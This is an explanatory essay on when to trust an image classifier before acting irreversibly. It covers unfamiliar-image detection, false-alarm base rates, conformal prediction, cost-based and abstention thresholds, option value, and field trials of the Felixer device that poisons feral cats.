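Better networks help, but they still accept some unfamiliar images. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested a strong classifier, EVA02-L, with 21 detectors. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, the system with the best detector for each collection also accepted 5.8% of the unfamiliar images in one far collection, 16.9% in NINCO and 33.1% in SSB-hard.

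They also built a harder collection from ImageNet's own mistakes. It has 655 validation images of objects that fit none of the 1,000 labels. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, which the original annotators had labelled "electric ray". EVA02-L accepted 65.0% of these images. People had also accepted them as examples of an ImageNet class, so many are hard for people too, and a classifier's failure to flag one isn't always unintuitive.

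A further test suggests where the difficulty lies. Some networks can measure how well a picture matches any written name, so a detector can compare the label names with a list of other names:

familiarity = match with label names / (match with label names + match with other names)

Without a list of additional names, eight such networks accepted 77.8% of the 655 images on average. Adding about 19,600 GPT-generated names of things similar to the labels reduced this to 58.6%. Using the actual names of the unfamiliar objects instead reduced it to 13.8%. The networks could therefore mostly tell a barb from a ray, but only when "barb" was on the list.

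### Why most alarms are false

As with people's predictions of errors, most of a detector's alarms are false when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. That is about as good as EVA02-L's result on the far collection mentioned above. Out of a million images:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
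|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unfamiliar images | 950 | 50 |
| 999,000 familiar images | 49,950 | 949,050 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms are right, or about 1.9%. A camera that checks one frame per second would produce around 4,400 alarms a day. In general, if a share b of images is unfamiliar and the detector flags a share r of those and a share f of familiar ones, then

share of alarms that are right = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

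For half of the alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one familiar image in 1,000. No detector in the tests above comes close to that while catching 95% of unfamiliar images. The Vendi detector wrongly flagged 47.1% of familiar images in the NINCO test, and at that rate only 0.2% of the alarms would be right.

The detector would still be useful in some systems. Among the images it doesn't flag, only about one in 19,000 is unfamiliar, compared with one in 1,000 before screening. If an alarm only stops a trap from firing, 50,000 false alarms may be acceptable. But if a person has to check each flagged image, almost all of them will be familiar, and the person may stop paying attention.

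Unfamiliar images may also be much more common right after a system moves to a new place. If one image in ten is unfamiliar, 68% of the same detector's alarms are correct. A sudden rise in alarms can therefore be informative even when a single alarm is not.

### Limits of learning from familiar images

A more direct approach is to model how probable each image is and flag improbable ones, but this can fail badly. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) found that models trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to those photographs.

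This can happen because the most probable single point can be very untypical. If an image consists of 3,072 independent values, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the probability density is highest when every value is 0, which gives a uniform grey image. The sum of the squared values is 0 for that image but nearly always between about 2,800 and 3,350 for a random one, so a nearly uniform image would practically never occur. House numbers are smoother and vary less than photographs of animals, which may bring them closer to this high-density centre.

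*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang et al., 2022) proves that no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar images reliably for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar sources. One reason is that when the same picture could come from either source, any detector will be wrong in one of the two cases. Another is that training images show what is familiar but not what else might turn up. If a detector accepts any unfamiliar images, there could be a source that produces only those images. An attacker can search for them, just as attackers evade detectors of manipulated images.

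The proof does not rule out successful detection when the possibilities are narrower, and Fang and colleagues describe conditions under which detection is learnable. Detection is more promising for a camera on a fixed factory line, where only a few things can go wrong, than for a camera in a forest.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these methods don't measure whether an image is unfamiliar. Softmax and energy scores measure how strongly the network favours its labels. The network may be unsure whether a dog is a husky or a malamute even when both breeds are familiar, and an unfamiliar object can strongly resemble one label. Feature distance has a similar problem. Training a network to separate cats from dogs doesn't require it to keep the information that separates either from a fox, so a fox's features may lie among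 those of the dogs.

This objection is right about what the scores measure, but the scores can still be useful because distance and unfamiliarity often occur together, as the far results show. The objection matters most for near cases, where the network may have discarded the detail that distinguishes the unfamiliar object from familiar ones.

### Do detectors catch actual errors?

For someone deciding whether to act on a label, whether the label is wrong matters more than whether the image is unfamiliar. A classifier can label an unusual image correctly, and relying on a shortcut can lead it to mislabel a familiar-looking one.

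Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and newly collected pictures of familiar objects to the images that a detector should accept. The AUROC of the softmax baseline on near images fell from 76.0 to 60.8, and most other detectors also lost more than ten points. The paper counts this as a failure, because a person would still call a blurred dog a dog. But the classifier's accuracy was only 54% on the larger set, compared with 76% on ordinary pictures, so many of the supposed false alarms may have been for images it had mislabelled.

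FD-Shifts, a benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues (2023), scores detectors by how well they separate a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones, whatever caused the error. The plain softmax score was the best method overall across its tests. Newer detectors were better at spotting unfamiliar images, but not at spotting errors in general.

A detector can also learn from a classifier's errors. In their 2026 work on correcting cat-and-dog confusions and skin-lesion errors, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates trained one program to predict from the softmax scores whether the classifier's label was wrong. A second program predicted whether the wrong label and the correct one belonged to different groups, such as benign and malignant. If both answers were yes, the system switched to the highest-scoring label in the other group.

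The paper compares the first program with a simple rule that flags any image with below-average confidence. The table's figures for the share of errors caught are calculated from the paper's precision and F1 scores. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and F1 combines precision with the share of errors caught.

| Images | Errors caught, simple rule | Flags that were right | Errors caught, trained program | Flags that were right |
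|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 76% | 51% | 28% | 62% |
| Skin lesions | 72% | 45% | 39% | 67% |
| Prostate tissue | 54% | 48% | 10% | 49% |

The trained program raised fewer false flags on pets and skin lesions but missed most errors in all three tests. That trade-off is sensible if the system automatically changes every label it flags, since a false flag can turn a right answer into a wrong one, but it is a poor one if the aim is to stop before a harmful act.

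The corrections helped somewhat. On prostate tissue, cancerous samples labelled benign fell from 136 to 115, and benign samples labelled cancerous fell from 55 to 52. For skin lesions, all of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The method also can't handle unfamiliar objects, because it uses only the softmax scores and can only swap one existing label for another.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

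Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of a single one, with a guarantee that the set contains the right label at least, say, 90% of the time. It works with any classifier and needs only some labelled images that engineers did not use for training, called the calibration set. With n calibration images and an allowed error rate e, the steps are:

1. For each calibration image, calculate 1 minus the softmax score of the correct label. A high number means that the classifier did badly.
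2. Sort these numbers from low to high and take the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − e), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For a new image, output every label whose softmax score is at least 1 − q.

The proof ranks the new image's number among those of the calibration images. Suppose there are 99 calibration images and e is 0.1, so q is the 90th number. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 numbers are ranked together. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90 places, and whenever it does, the set includes the correct label. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated for this to hold, but a bad classifier produces larger sets.

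If q is 0.9, the set includes every label with a score of at least 0.1. For the cat picture with scores of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, the set contains "cat" and "dog". An empty or very large set can be a reason to call a person.

Like test accuracy, the 90% is an average over all images, so it can hide poor performance on one group. It also may not hold for the images on which the system acts. For example, a trap that fires whenever the set contains only "fox" could be wrong in more than 10% of those cases.

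The guarantee no longer holds when new images differ in kind from the calibration set. If engineers calibrate on daytime pictures and then run the camera at night, the correct labels will tend to get lower scores, so the new images will mostly land near the bad end of the ranking instead of having an equal chance of each place. If half of them fall beyond q, the sets contain the right label only 50% of the time, and this may not be apparent from the size of the sets. Coverage is zero for an object outside the label list, such as the toaster, which gets the same set as the cat, "cat" and "dog".

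Engineers can apply the same ranking idea to a detector's unfamiliarity scores, flagging a new image if its score would rank in the highest 5% of the calibration set. This limits false alarms on familiar images to about 5%, but doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of unfamiliar ones. With such a threshold, EVA02-L accepted almost two thirds of the mislabelled objects from ImageNet. Recalibrating on labelled pictures from the new camera or hospital restores the guarantee for objects on the label list, as long as later pictures come from the same source.

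## How should a decision rule change when an error cannot be undone?

Even when a classifier's confidence is well calibrated, the decision to act on its label also depends on how bad a wrong act or a missed target would be, and on whether anyone can check before acting. For many decisions, a single threshold on the probability is enough. When the harm is permanent, checking first is often worthwhile even if the probability is well above that threshold, but only if the check doesn't repeat the classifier's mistake.

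### The cost threshold

Let p be the probability that the target is there. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and not acting has an expected cost of p × C(miss). Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version that also accounts for the consequences of correct decisions. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which ordinary two-label classifiers use implicitly. If a missed melanoma is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%, so doctors should biopsy some moles that are very probably harmless. If a false alarm is 100 times as bad as a miss, the threshold is about 99%.

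The best threshold depends only on the ratio of the harms from the two errors, but that ratio can differ from case to case. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank that approves a fraudulent card payment loses the amount of the payment, so it should refuse large payments at a lower probability of fraud than small ones. A false alarm about a gun may do more harm in a crowded corridor than in an empty warehouse, so one threshold may not suit every camera.

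Elkan also warns that people often measure some costs against the situation before the decision and others against what would have happened under a different decision. Measuring every gain and loss from the same starting point avoids this mistake.

### Chow's rule for abstention

The loss-based threshold allows only two choices, acting and not acting. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for a system that can also abstain. In the simplest case, every error has a loss of 1 and every abstention has a loss of c. If the most probable label has probability p, giving it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the system should abstain when p is below 1 − c. For example, if abstaining has a loss of 0.2, the system should give a label only when p is above 0.8.

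An error in estimating p changes the decision only if it moves the estimate across the limit, so the estimate doesn't have to be exact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a limit of 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

When the two kinds of error have different costs, the same reasoning gives two limits. If abstaining costs k, the system should

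- act if p > 1 − k / C(false alarm)
- do nothing if p < k / C(miss)
- abstain if p lies between these limits.

As false alarms become more harmful, the upper limit approaches 1. The rule treats k as fixed, so it works best when the person or test that receives the case is nearly always right. Otherwise, k has to include the harm from their mistakes.

### Why the threshold alone is not enough

Suppose a system is 90% sure it has found its target. A correct act gains 1, a wrong act loses 5, and not acting changes nothing, so a miss only forgoes the gain of 1. The system should act when its confidence is above 5 / (5 + 1), or about 0.83. Its confidence is 0.9, so it should act, for an average gain of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4.

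If the system can first take a second look that is always right but lowers the payoff by 0.1, it acts only when the target is there, and its expected payoff is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.8. That is twice the expected payoff of acting immediately, even though the probability was already above the threshold.

If someone can instead reverse the wrong act, so that the total loss is only 0.2, acting at once is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.88. The second look then isn't worth taking.

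| | Wrong act loses 5 | Wrong act loses 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for acting rather than doing nothing | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Value of acting now | 0.4 | 0.88 |
| Value of a perfect second look first | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Probability needed to act without a second look | 0.98 | 0.5 |

A probability of 0.9 passes the cost threshold in both columns, so under this rule one should act in both. That is a mistake in the first column, because the rule compares acting only with doing nothing and leaves out the option of finding out more first. Better information that arrives after acting can help correct an error only if the act is reversible.

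Acting at once can be the better choice even when a wrong act can be only partly repaired. With p at 0.9, acting now beats the second look whenever a wrong act loses less than 1, so repairing more than 80% of the original loss of 5 is enough. Treating irreversibility as a matter of degree also avoids a definitional problem. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction.

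### Option value

Economists worked out the value of waiting while studying land use. The basic papers, both from 1974, are Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and an article by Claude Henry on investment decisions. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) gives a simple version of the problem. A planner can develop a piece of land now, or preserve it and decide again later. Development is permanent, and the planner will know more about its benefits by the second decision.

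Let A be the value of acting and B the value of not acting, both of which depend on facts that the planner doesn't yet know. With E for the average over the possible facts, the option value is

E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

The first term is the average result if the planner learns the facts and then chooses. The second is the result if the planner has to choose using only the averages. The difference is never negative, because a planner who knows the facts can always make the choice they would have made without them.

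In the example with a loss of 5, the best choice when we know whether the target is there gives 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't, which averages 0.9. The best choice without that information averages 0.4. The option value is therefore 0.5, so the second look is worthwhile because it lowers the payoff by only 0.1. For the reversible act, the option value is 0.9 − 0.88 = 0.02, so the look isn't worthwhile. Waiting before the irreversible act doesn't require an aversion to risk, since it gives a higher average payoff.

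*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) separates the value of being able to act later from the value of what one learns in the meantime. The decision-maker should act now only if the expected gain exceeds the sum of the two. In one example, acting later without learning anything is worth 0.3, and the information adds 0.5. Acting now is worth only 0.4, less than the total of 0.8, so the decision-maker should wait.

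*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, notes that waiting has this advantage only if the missing information can be obtained. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the case for waiting can also disappear when only the irreversible act reveals the facts, as might happen with releasing genetically modified organisms. This is rarely a problem for a single label, since a person can usually identify an animal without killing it.

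Option value can also matter less than the ordinary costs and benefits, as it did in a study of forests in Costa Rica that the OECD describes. A rough estimate of the harm from each kind of error may therefore be the best place to start.

### How many looks are enough?

In practice, a second check is seldom perfect, so a third may also be worthwhile. During the Second World War, the US government's Statistical Research Group studied when to stop collecting evidence. Abraham Wald solved the problem and published his method in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

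QuantEcon's online economics lecture *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* explains the solution using probabilities and losses. The observer starts with a probability that the target is there and updates it after each look. Under the best rule, the observer acts once the probability reaches an upper limit, dismisses the case once it reaches a lower limit, and otherwise looks again. The limits don't change with the number of looks already taken.

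QuantEcon's example assigns a loss of 25 to each kind of error and 1.25 to each look, which puts the limits at about 0.26 and 0.79. In 500 simulated cases without a target, starting from a probability of 0.5, the observer took an average of 2.82 looks and was right 80% of the time. Doubling the loss per look leads the observer to take fewer looks and make more errors.

No further look is worthwhile if its cost is at least

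C(false alarm) × C(miss) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

In the earlier example, another look is worth at most 0.83 when a wrong act loses 5 and at most 0.17 when it loses 0.2, so the maximum is five times as high for the irreversible act.

If a look gives a result that is nine times as likely with a target as without one, it multiplies the odds that a target is there by nine. Starting from even odds, one such result gives 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%. Two such results give 81 to 1 (98.8%), and three give 729 to 1 (99.9%). But multiplying the odds this way is valid only if the looks are independent once we know whether the target is there.

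### A second look that repeats the error

Successive video frames from one camera are not independent, so a classifier that mistakes a bag of crisps for a gun will probably do so again in the next frame. If one frame raises the odds that the object is a gun from even to 9 to 1, a program that treated ten such frames as independent would calculate odds of about 3.5 billion to 1, when the true odds could still be 9 to 1.

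If the second look always repeats the first look's error, it adds nothing, and waiting is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 in the worked example. That is worse than acting at once. In between, let r be the share of the first look's errors that the second look repeats, and assume that the second look recognises every real target. If the system acts whenever the second look agrees with the first, waiting is worth

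0.9 − 0.1 × r × loss − 0.1

The table gives this value for two sizes of loss.

| Share of errors repeated | Wrong act loses 5 | Wrong act loses 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.55 | −1.70 |
| All | 0.30 | −4.20 |
| Best choice without a second look | 0.40 (act now) | 0 (do nothing) |

A second look has to be more independent when the permanent harm is worse. With a loss of 5, even a poor second look is worthwhile if it repeats less than 80% of the errors, but with a loss of 50, it must repeat less than 16%.

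Using a different classifier may not be enough, because networks trained for the same task share many errors. A different kind of evidence, such as the animal's weight, is less likely to fail on the same cases. A person is an especially good second check for unintuitive failures, because r is close to zero for errors that people wouldn't make, as long as the person has time to look at the image and actually does. A person helps much less with errors that people share, such as mistaking a toy gun for a real one.

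### When the probability is wrong

All of these rules need p, the probability that the label is right, but a classifier supplies only a confidence score. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, the cost ratio is a safe threshold if the model is calibrated and the data are representative and plentiful. These conditions are harder to meet for irreversible decisions, which require a very high p. If a wrong act loses 1,000 and a perfect second look loses 0.1, the system should act without the second look only when p is above 0.9999. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 30,000 labels at that confidence, with no errors, to check that such labels are right that often.

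The probability also depends on how common the target is. Elkan proves a formula for correcting it, which is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (odds of a target in use / odds of a target in training)

A fox classifier trained on equal numbers of foxes and other animals might give a picture a well-calibrated confidence of 0.9 for "fox", or odds of 9 to 1. If only one animal in ten at a new site is a fox, the odds before seeing the picture are 1 to 9, instead of the 1 to 1 in training. The corrected odds for the picture are 9 × 1/9 = 1, so the probability of a fox is 50%, far below the threshold of 0.83. If one animal in 100 is a fox, the probability is about 8%. The formula assumes that foxes and other animals look the same at the new site as in the training pictures, so it can't correct for new backgrounds or species.

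On familiar images, abstaining when confidence is low works well. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested this with a CIFAR-10 classifier that got 7.1% of test images wrong. With 1,000 labelled images used to set the confidence threshold, the best method accepted 84.8% of the test images and got 2.05% of those wrong. It guaranteed, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 5% among accepted labels. With 250 labelled images, two of the five methods couldn't guarantee that 5% limit. As with conformal prediction, the guarantee holds only on average and only for images from the same source as the labelled ones.

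Under distribution shift, abstention can fail almost completely. *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 networks on satellite and aerial images with simulated disturbances. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, yet nearly all labels still passed the confidence limit. At that accuracy, each act in the worked example would lose 4.1 on average (0.15 × 1 − 0.85 × 5). Temperature scaling and averaging several models did not solve the problem. A third method roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

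*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found a similar pattern, including on tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data. As the test images differed more from the training images, low confidence became worse at picking out the ones the classifier got wrong. Temperature scaling improved calibration but didn't fix this, because with two labels it can't change how the images rank by confidence.

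A system's confidence may not fall when it has less evidence. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that Gemini's confidence changed only modestly when it received a third as many frames from a video. A rule that triggers a second look only when confidence is low might therefore not trigger one when the system has missed most of the scene.

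Abstention is still the right kind of remedy. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that a guarantee against every possible shift requires either assumptions about the shift or a system that abstains on some inputs. Choosing those inputs is difficult because the signals for abstaining are weakest on unfamiliar objects that resemble the target. Before an irreversible act, it may be safer to always require positive evidence from another source than to wait for the classifier to indicate uncertainty.

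### One defect in many copies

The calculations so far concern a single decision, but a company may install the same classifier in thousands of devices. For example, 1,000 devices might each encounter a certain harmless object once a day, and the classifier might always mistake it for the target. If the operators take a week to notice and correct the problem, the devices will have acted wrongly 7,000 times, compared with seven times for a single device.

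If the software makes 7,000 errors and the acts are reversible, the operators can correct the software and repair the damage. At a loss of 0.2 per error, the total loss is 1,400. If each error instead causes a permanent loss of 5, the total is 35,000, and correcting the software only prevents further harm.

The average error rate doesn't show whether many errors will happen at once. If each of 1,000 devices independently has a one in 1,000 chance of a wrong act each day, there will be one wrong act a day on average, and more than five on only about one day in 1,700. Now suppose that the devices err only in a rare kind of weather, which occurs on one day in 1,000 and makes all of them err. The average is still one wrong act a day, but all 1,000 happen on the same day, so nobody can learn from the first in time to prevent the others. A wild population might withstand one death a day but not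 1,000 deaths at once.

Copies also have an advantage, since one correction fixes them all, whereas a supervisor has to retrain guards individually. To benefit from this, operators need to find the defect while few devices can act on it. If only ten of the devices were active in the first week, the same defect would cause 70 wrong acts instead of 7,000. Starting small therefore preserves option value in the decision to install the system. Operators can also run the classifier without letting it act and compare its labels with what was there, which avoids Charlier's problem of having to cause harm to learn about it.

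### When doing nothing is also irreversible

The case for waiting depends on still being able to act later. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an online essay, points out that delay can gradually reduce the benefits of acting or remove the chance to act. The OECD chapter gives climate policy as an example. Money spent on emission cuts may be impossible to recover, but the damage from warming that continues while governments wait for better evidence may also be irreversible.

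Waiting for a second look at an image can also cause irreversible harm. A melanoma may spread before the next appointment, and a predator that escapes may kill the last birds in a colony. In the worked example, suppose that one real target in ten escapes during the second look. If escaped targets do no harm, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.71, which is still more than acting now. If each escaped target causes a permanent loss of 20, waiting is worth 0.9 × (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20) − 0.1 = −1.09, and acting at once is better.

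| | Missed target does no further harm | Missed target causes a loss of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −18 |
| Act now | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Perfect second look, but one target in ten escapes | 0.71 | −1.09 |

With a loss of 20, the second look is worthwhile only if fewer than about 2% of targets escape. Above that rate, a rule that always required a second look would do more harm than acting at once, even though it seems cautious.

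A cautious rule also harms people. Of 1,000 alarms that are each 90% likely to be right, about 900 are real, so a system that never acts prevents about 100 wrong acts but misses about 900 real targets. A wrong act leaves an obvious victim, but people harmed because the system dismissed a real target may never learn that it could have helped them.

Treating all irreversible harm as infinitely bad doesn't help. If only false alarms were irreversible, the threshold would be 1 and the system would never act. If misses were irreversible as well, the formula would divide infinity by infinity and give no answer. Someone has to compare the two harms, even if the numbers are rough. Raising the estimated loss from a false alarm from 5 to 50 moves the original threshold from 0.83 to 0.98, so a plausible range of estimates may leave some cases undecided.

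Designers can sometimes avoid the choice by splitting the act into two steps. A cage trap, for example, keeps an animal from escaping while someone checks what it is. If holding and checking together lower the value of the result by 0.1 and no target escapes, the result is worth 0.8 in both columns of the table, more than any other option. Holding can also do harm, for instance if a caged animal injures itself. But in this example, it is still better than acting at once in both columns, as long as holding and checking lower the value by less than 0.5 in total.

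## What happened when a machine was allowed to poison the animals it recognised?

Unlike a cage trap, the Felixer, an Australian device for killing feral cats, gives people no time to check the animal before it is harmed. When its sensors detect a cat, it immediately squirts poison gel onto the animal's fur, and the cat swallows the gel while grooming. Field trials show that the Felixer doesn't fire at nearly all animals other than cats and foxes, yet a noticeable share of its shots can still hit the wrong animal. It also made new kinds of mistakes when moved to places with different animals.

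### How the Felixer recognises a cat

Early Felixers did not classify images. They had four laser rangefinders in a diamond pattern and a simple set of rules, which Rickards, Read and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?*, describe. The device fired only if the passing animal

- blocked two of the beams at once, at about the same distance
- stayed below the top beam
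- blocked the bottom beam no longer than a walking cat's legs would
- moved at about the speed of a cat or fox.

The camera on these models only recorded what had passed. Later models added an AI camera that recognises cats and works with the lasers. The early errors show what can happen when a program releases poison based on its own label, although that program was not an image classifier. Nobody looking at the photographs would make most of these errors.

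The poison itself acts as a second, independent safeguard. Each cartridge contains 8 mg of sodium fluoroacetate, known as 1080, which some native Australian plants produce. Read, Bowden and colleagues report in *Target specificity of the felixer grooming 'trap'* that native animals that evolved alongside these plants tolerate the poison better than cats and foxes do. One cartridge holds about five times the dose that kills half of all cats, but a female red kangaroo would have to swallow ten cartridges to face the same risk. This safeguard doesn't protect dogs, which can die from a fifth of a cartridge, so pets near a Felixer need a Bluetooth tag that switches it off.

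### 304 shots in the desert

*Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* (Pedler, Read and colleagues, 2024) reports the longest trial, which ran up to nine Felixers for 30 months in the Strzelecki Desert. Two of the researchers hold shares in the manufacturer, but they did not collect or analyse the Felixer data. The devices recorded 17,425 passing animals and objects. They fired at 292 of 1,144 cats, one fox, and 11 things that were neither: nine kangaroos, a tumbleweed and a greater bilby (a long-eared burrowing marsupial). All nine kangaroos were moving slowly on all fours.

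Pedler and colleagues report a specificity of 99.93%, which is the share of non-targets that the device correctly ignored:

1 − 11 / 16,277 = 99.93%

But the devices fired only 304 times, so the share of shots that were wrong is

11 / 304 = 3.6%

Both figures are correct. The first has a very large denominator, which includes more than 5,500 passes by small rodents, 2,389 by vehicles and about 3,500 records with no visible animal. As with alarms for unfamiliar images, the share of shots that are wrong depends on how common the target is.

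Two other results show how much the outcome can vary. One comes from a fenced reserve within the desert trial, where staff used Felixers against cats that had got in. The other comes from a forest trial in Western Australia, described in *Felixer™ grooming trap trial, 2020–23* (Wayne, Chambers and colleagues, 2023).

| Trial | Non-targets ignored | Shots at cats and foxes | Other shots | Share of shots wrong |
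|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, whole trial | 99.93% | 293 | 11 | 3.6% |
| Desert, fenced reserve only | 99.95% | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Forest, less cautious setting | 99.57% | 19 | 7 | 27% |

In the reserve, one shot killed a cat and the other hit a bilby, a species the reserve is meant to protect. Two shots are too few to estimate a rate. But a high share of shots are likely to be wrong wherever nearly every passing animal is native, which is also where managers most want to remove the last cat.

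### What does caution cost?

The laser models had a conservative setting and a less strict standard one. The table shows how often each led to a shot in the desert.

| Setting | Kangaroo passes | Cat passes |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.41% (4 of 979) | 20–23% |
| Standard | 2.25% (5 of 222) | 40–43% |

Out of 100 passes by each animal, the standard setting would fire at about two more kangaroos and 20 more cats than the conservative setting. The conservative setting is therefore better only if shooting a kangaroo is at least about eleven times as bad as missing a cat. That is hard to argue, because a kangaroo can survive several doses. The ratio is rough because it is based on nine shots at kangaroos, and the two settings were mostly in use at different times.

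The risk to bilbies is a stronger reason for caution. An average adult would have to swallow one and a half cartridges to reach the dose that kills half the bilbies that receive it, so a single cartridge could kill some. The Felixer that shot the bilby was on the standard setting, and staff had disturbed the ground in front of it.

A cat that the device does not fire at may come back. If every pass were independent, about 31% of cats would still be unshot after five passes on the conservative setting (0.79⁵), compared with 7% on the standard one (0.59⁵). In the fenced reserve, the device fired at the cat only on its seventh pass, 30 days after staff first detected it. Cats can also learn to avoid the device. One collared cat was startled when a Felixer fired without a cartridge. It often came near the devices during the nine more months that researchers tracked it, but none photographed it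 again.

Six of nine shots at cats with satellite collars were fatal. Collar data showed that four of the cats that died stopped moving between 1.5 and 7 hours after they were shot. In principle, someone could wash the gel off a wrongly shot animal during that time, but the Felixer normally works with nobody nearby.

### New habitats, new mistakes

The first trials other than the desert one went well. Scimex's *Felixer, the grooming trap, works to control feral cats* reports that Felixers in South Australia did not fire at any of 1,024 non-targets. On a farm on Kangaroo Island, they fired at 13 of 20 cats and did not fire in more than 1,300 encounters with other animals, according to the Kangaroo Island Landscape Board's *Successful toxic trial of grooming traps complete*.

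These clean records did not carry over to other places. Reardon-Smith (2025), an anthropologist who studies the people using the device, explains in *The bush turkey among the cats* that engineers designed it for dry country. After rangers and ecologists took it to places such as Kangaroo Island and the rainforests of Queensland, they found that Felixers had fired at koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs. Reardon-Smith gives no counts, so these cases can't show how common the errors were. Like the camera-trap classifiers that did worse at new sites, the device's rules worked well only among the animals engineers developed them for.

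Rickards and colleagues measured how often the device targeted other animals in Tasmania, without poison and mostly on a less cautious setting. It marked 23.1% of 528 passes by Tasmanian devils, an endangered species, as targets, compared with 48% of passes by cats. With poison loaded, it would have fired at devils about 122 times. The rate for wombats was also high, at 12%, but that was only three of 25 passes. The researchers had expected trouble with quolls, marsupial predators of roughly a cat's size and shape, but the device marked only one of 507 passes by spotted-tailed quolls and none of 154 by eastern quolls, probably because quolls have shorter legs and a bounding gait.

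Felixers are still not allowed on the Tasmanian mainland. A project due to finish in 2026 is training the AI camera to recognise devils, according to the Cradle Coast Authority's *Improving Felixer cat control technology for use in Tasmanian Devil habitat*.

### Testing without poison

The Tasmanian trial harmed no devils because the Felixer ran in camera-only mode, in which it records what it would have shot. The NFCFMC Program's *Feral cat management tool*, a national guide, requires at least two weeks in this mode at each site. Users may not load poison if the device marks more than 0.5% of non-target animals as targets. Reardon-Smith found that rangers and ecologists usually wait several months, until the errors stop, because they have to train the AI camera for each new setting.

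The 0.5% limit has two weaknesses. First, by the rule of three, a trial with no errors needs about 600 non-target passes to show that the rate is below 0.5%, and two weeks at a quiet site may not provide that many. Second, the limit, as Wayne and colleagues quote it, applies to all non-target species combined, except some with a high tolerance to 1080. If 1,000 mice and 20 devils pass a Felixer and it marks five of the devils as targets, the error rate is 5 / 1,020, or 0.49%. The site meets the limit even though the device would have shot a quarter of the devils.

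Location matters just as much. In Western Australia, Wayne and colleagues placed Felixers along the paths of tammar wallabies and got an error rate of 1.5% (two of 133 passes), well above the limit. At a site they had chosen for its cats, the error rate with the same setting was 0.10% (two of 1,955).

Camera-only trials may also overstate how many cats the device will shoot. On the conservative setting, Felixers in the forest marked 52% of passing cats as targets in camera-only mode but 31% when armed. Wayne and colleagues suspect that unharmed cats got used to the device and repeatedly walked past it, which gave the sensors a better view.

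### How much does the camera model's clean record prove?

In the desert, the AI camera model fired at 43.9% of passing cats, a slightly higher share than the laser models on their standard setting, and at nothing else. This is encouraging, but the model ran for only 601 trap nights (one device in place for one night). The laser models fired at 11 non-targets in 4,723 trap nights, or about one every 430 nights. At that rate, we would expect a laser model to fire at 1.4 non-targets in 601 nights, but it would have about a 25% chance (e^(−1.4)) of firing at none by luck.

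The rule of three puts the camera model's error rate below about one wrong shot in 200 nights, which could still be twice the lasers' rate. Nights may also be the wrong measure, because a device can only shoot a kangaroo that passes it. Red kangaroos and euros, a smaller kangaroo species, passed the Felixers 1,230 times in total. The two laser settings seem to account for 1,201 of these passes, which would leave only 29 for the camera model. A laser model on the standard setting would have about a 50% chance of making no wrong shots in that many passes.

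The manufacturer also updated the camera's recognition software several times during the trial, so the 601 nights combine results from different classifiers. The camera may well be much better than the lasers, since a kangaroo on all fours looks nothing like a cat in a photograph. But the desert trial is too small to confirm this, and it can't show how the camera would perform among koalas or devils. A larger trial of AI Felixers in Western Australia ran for just over a year across 2025 and 2026. Page reports in *Deploying AI in the war against feral cats* that cat activity fell, but that scientists are still analysing the data.

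### A net instead of poison

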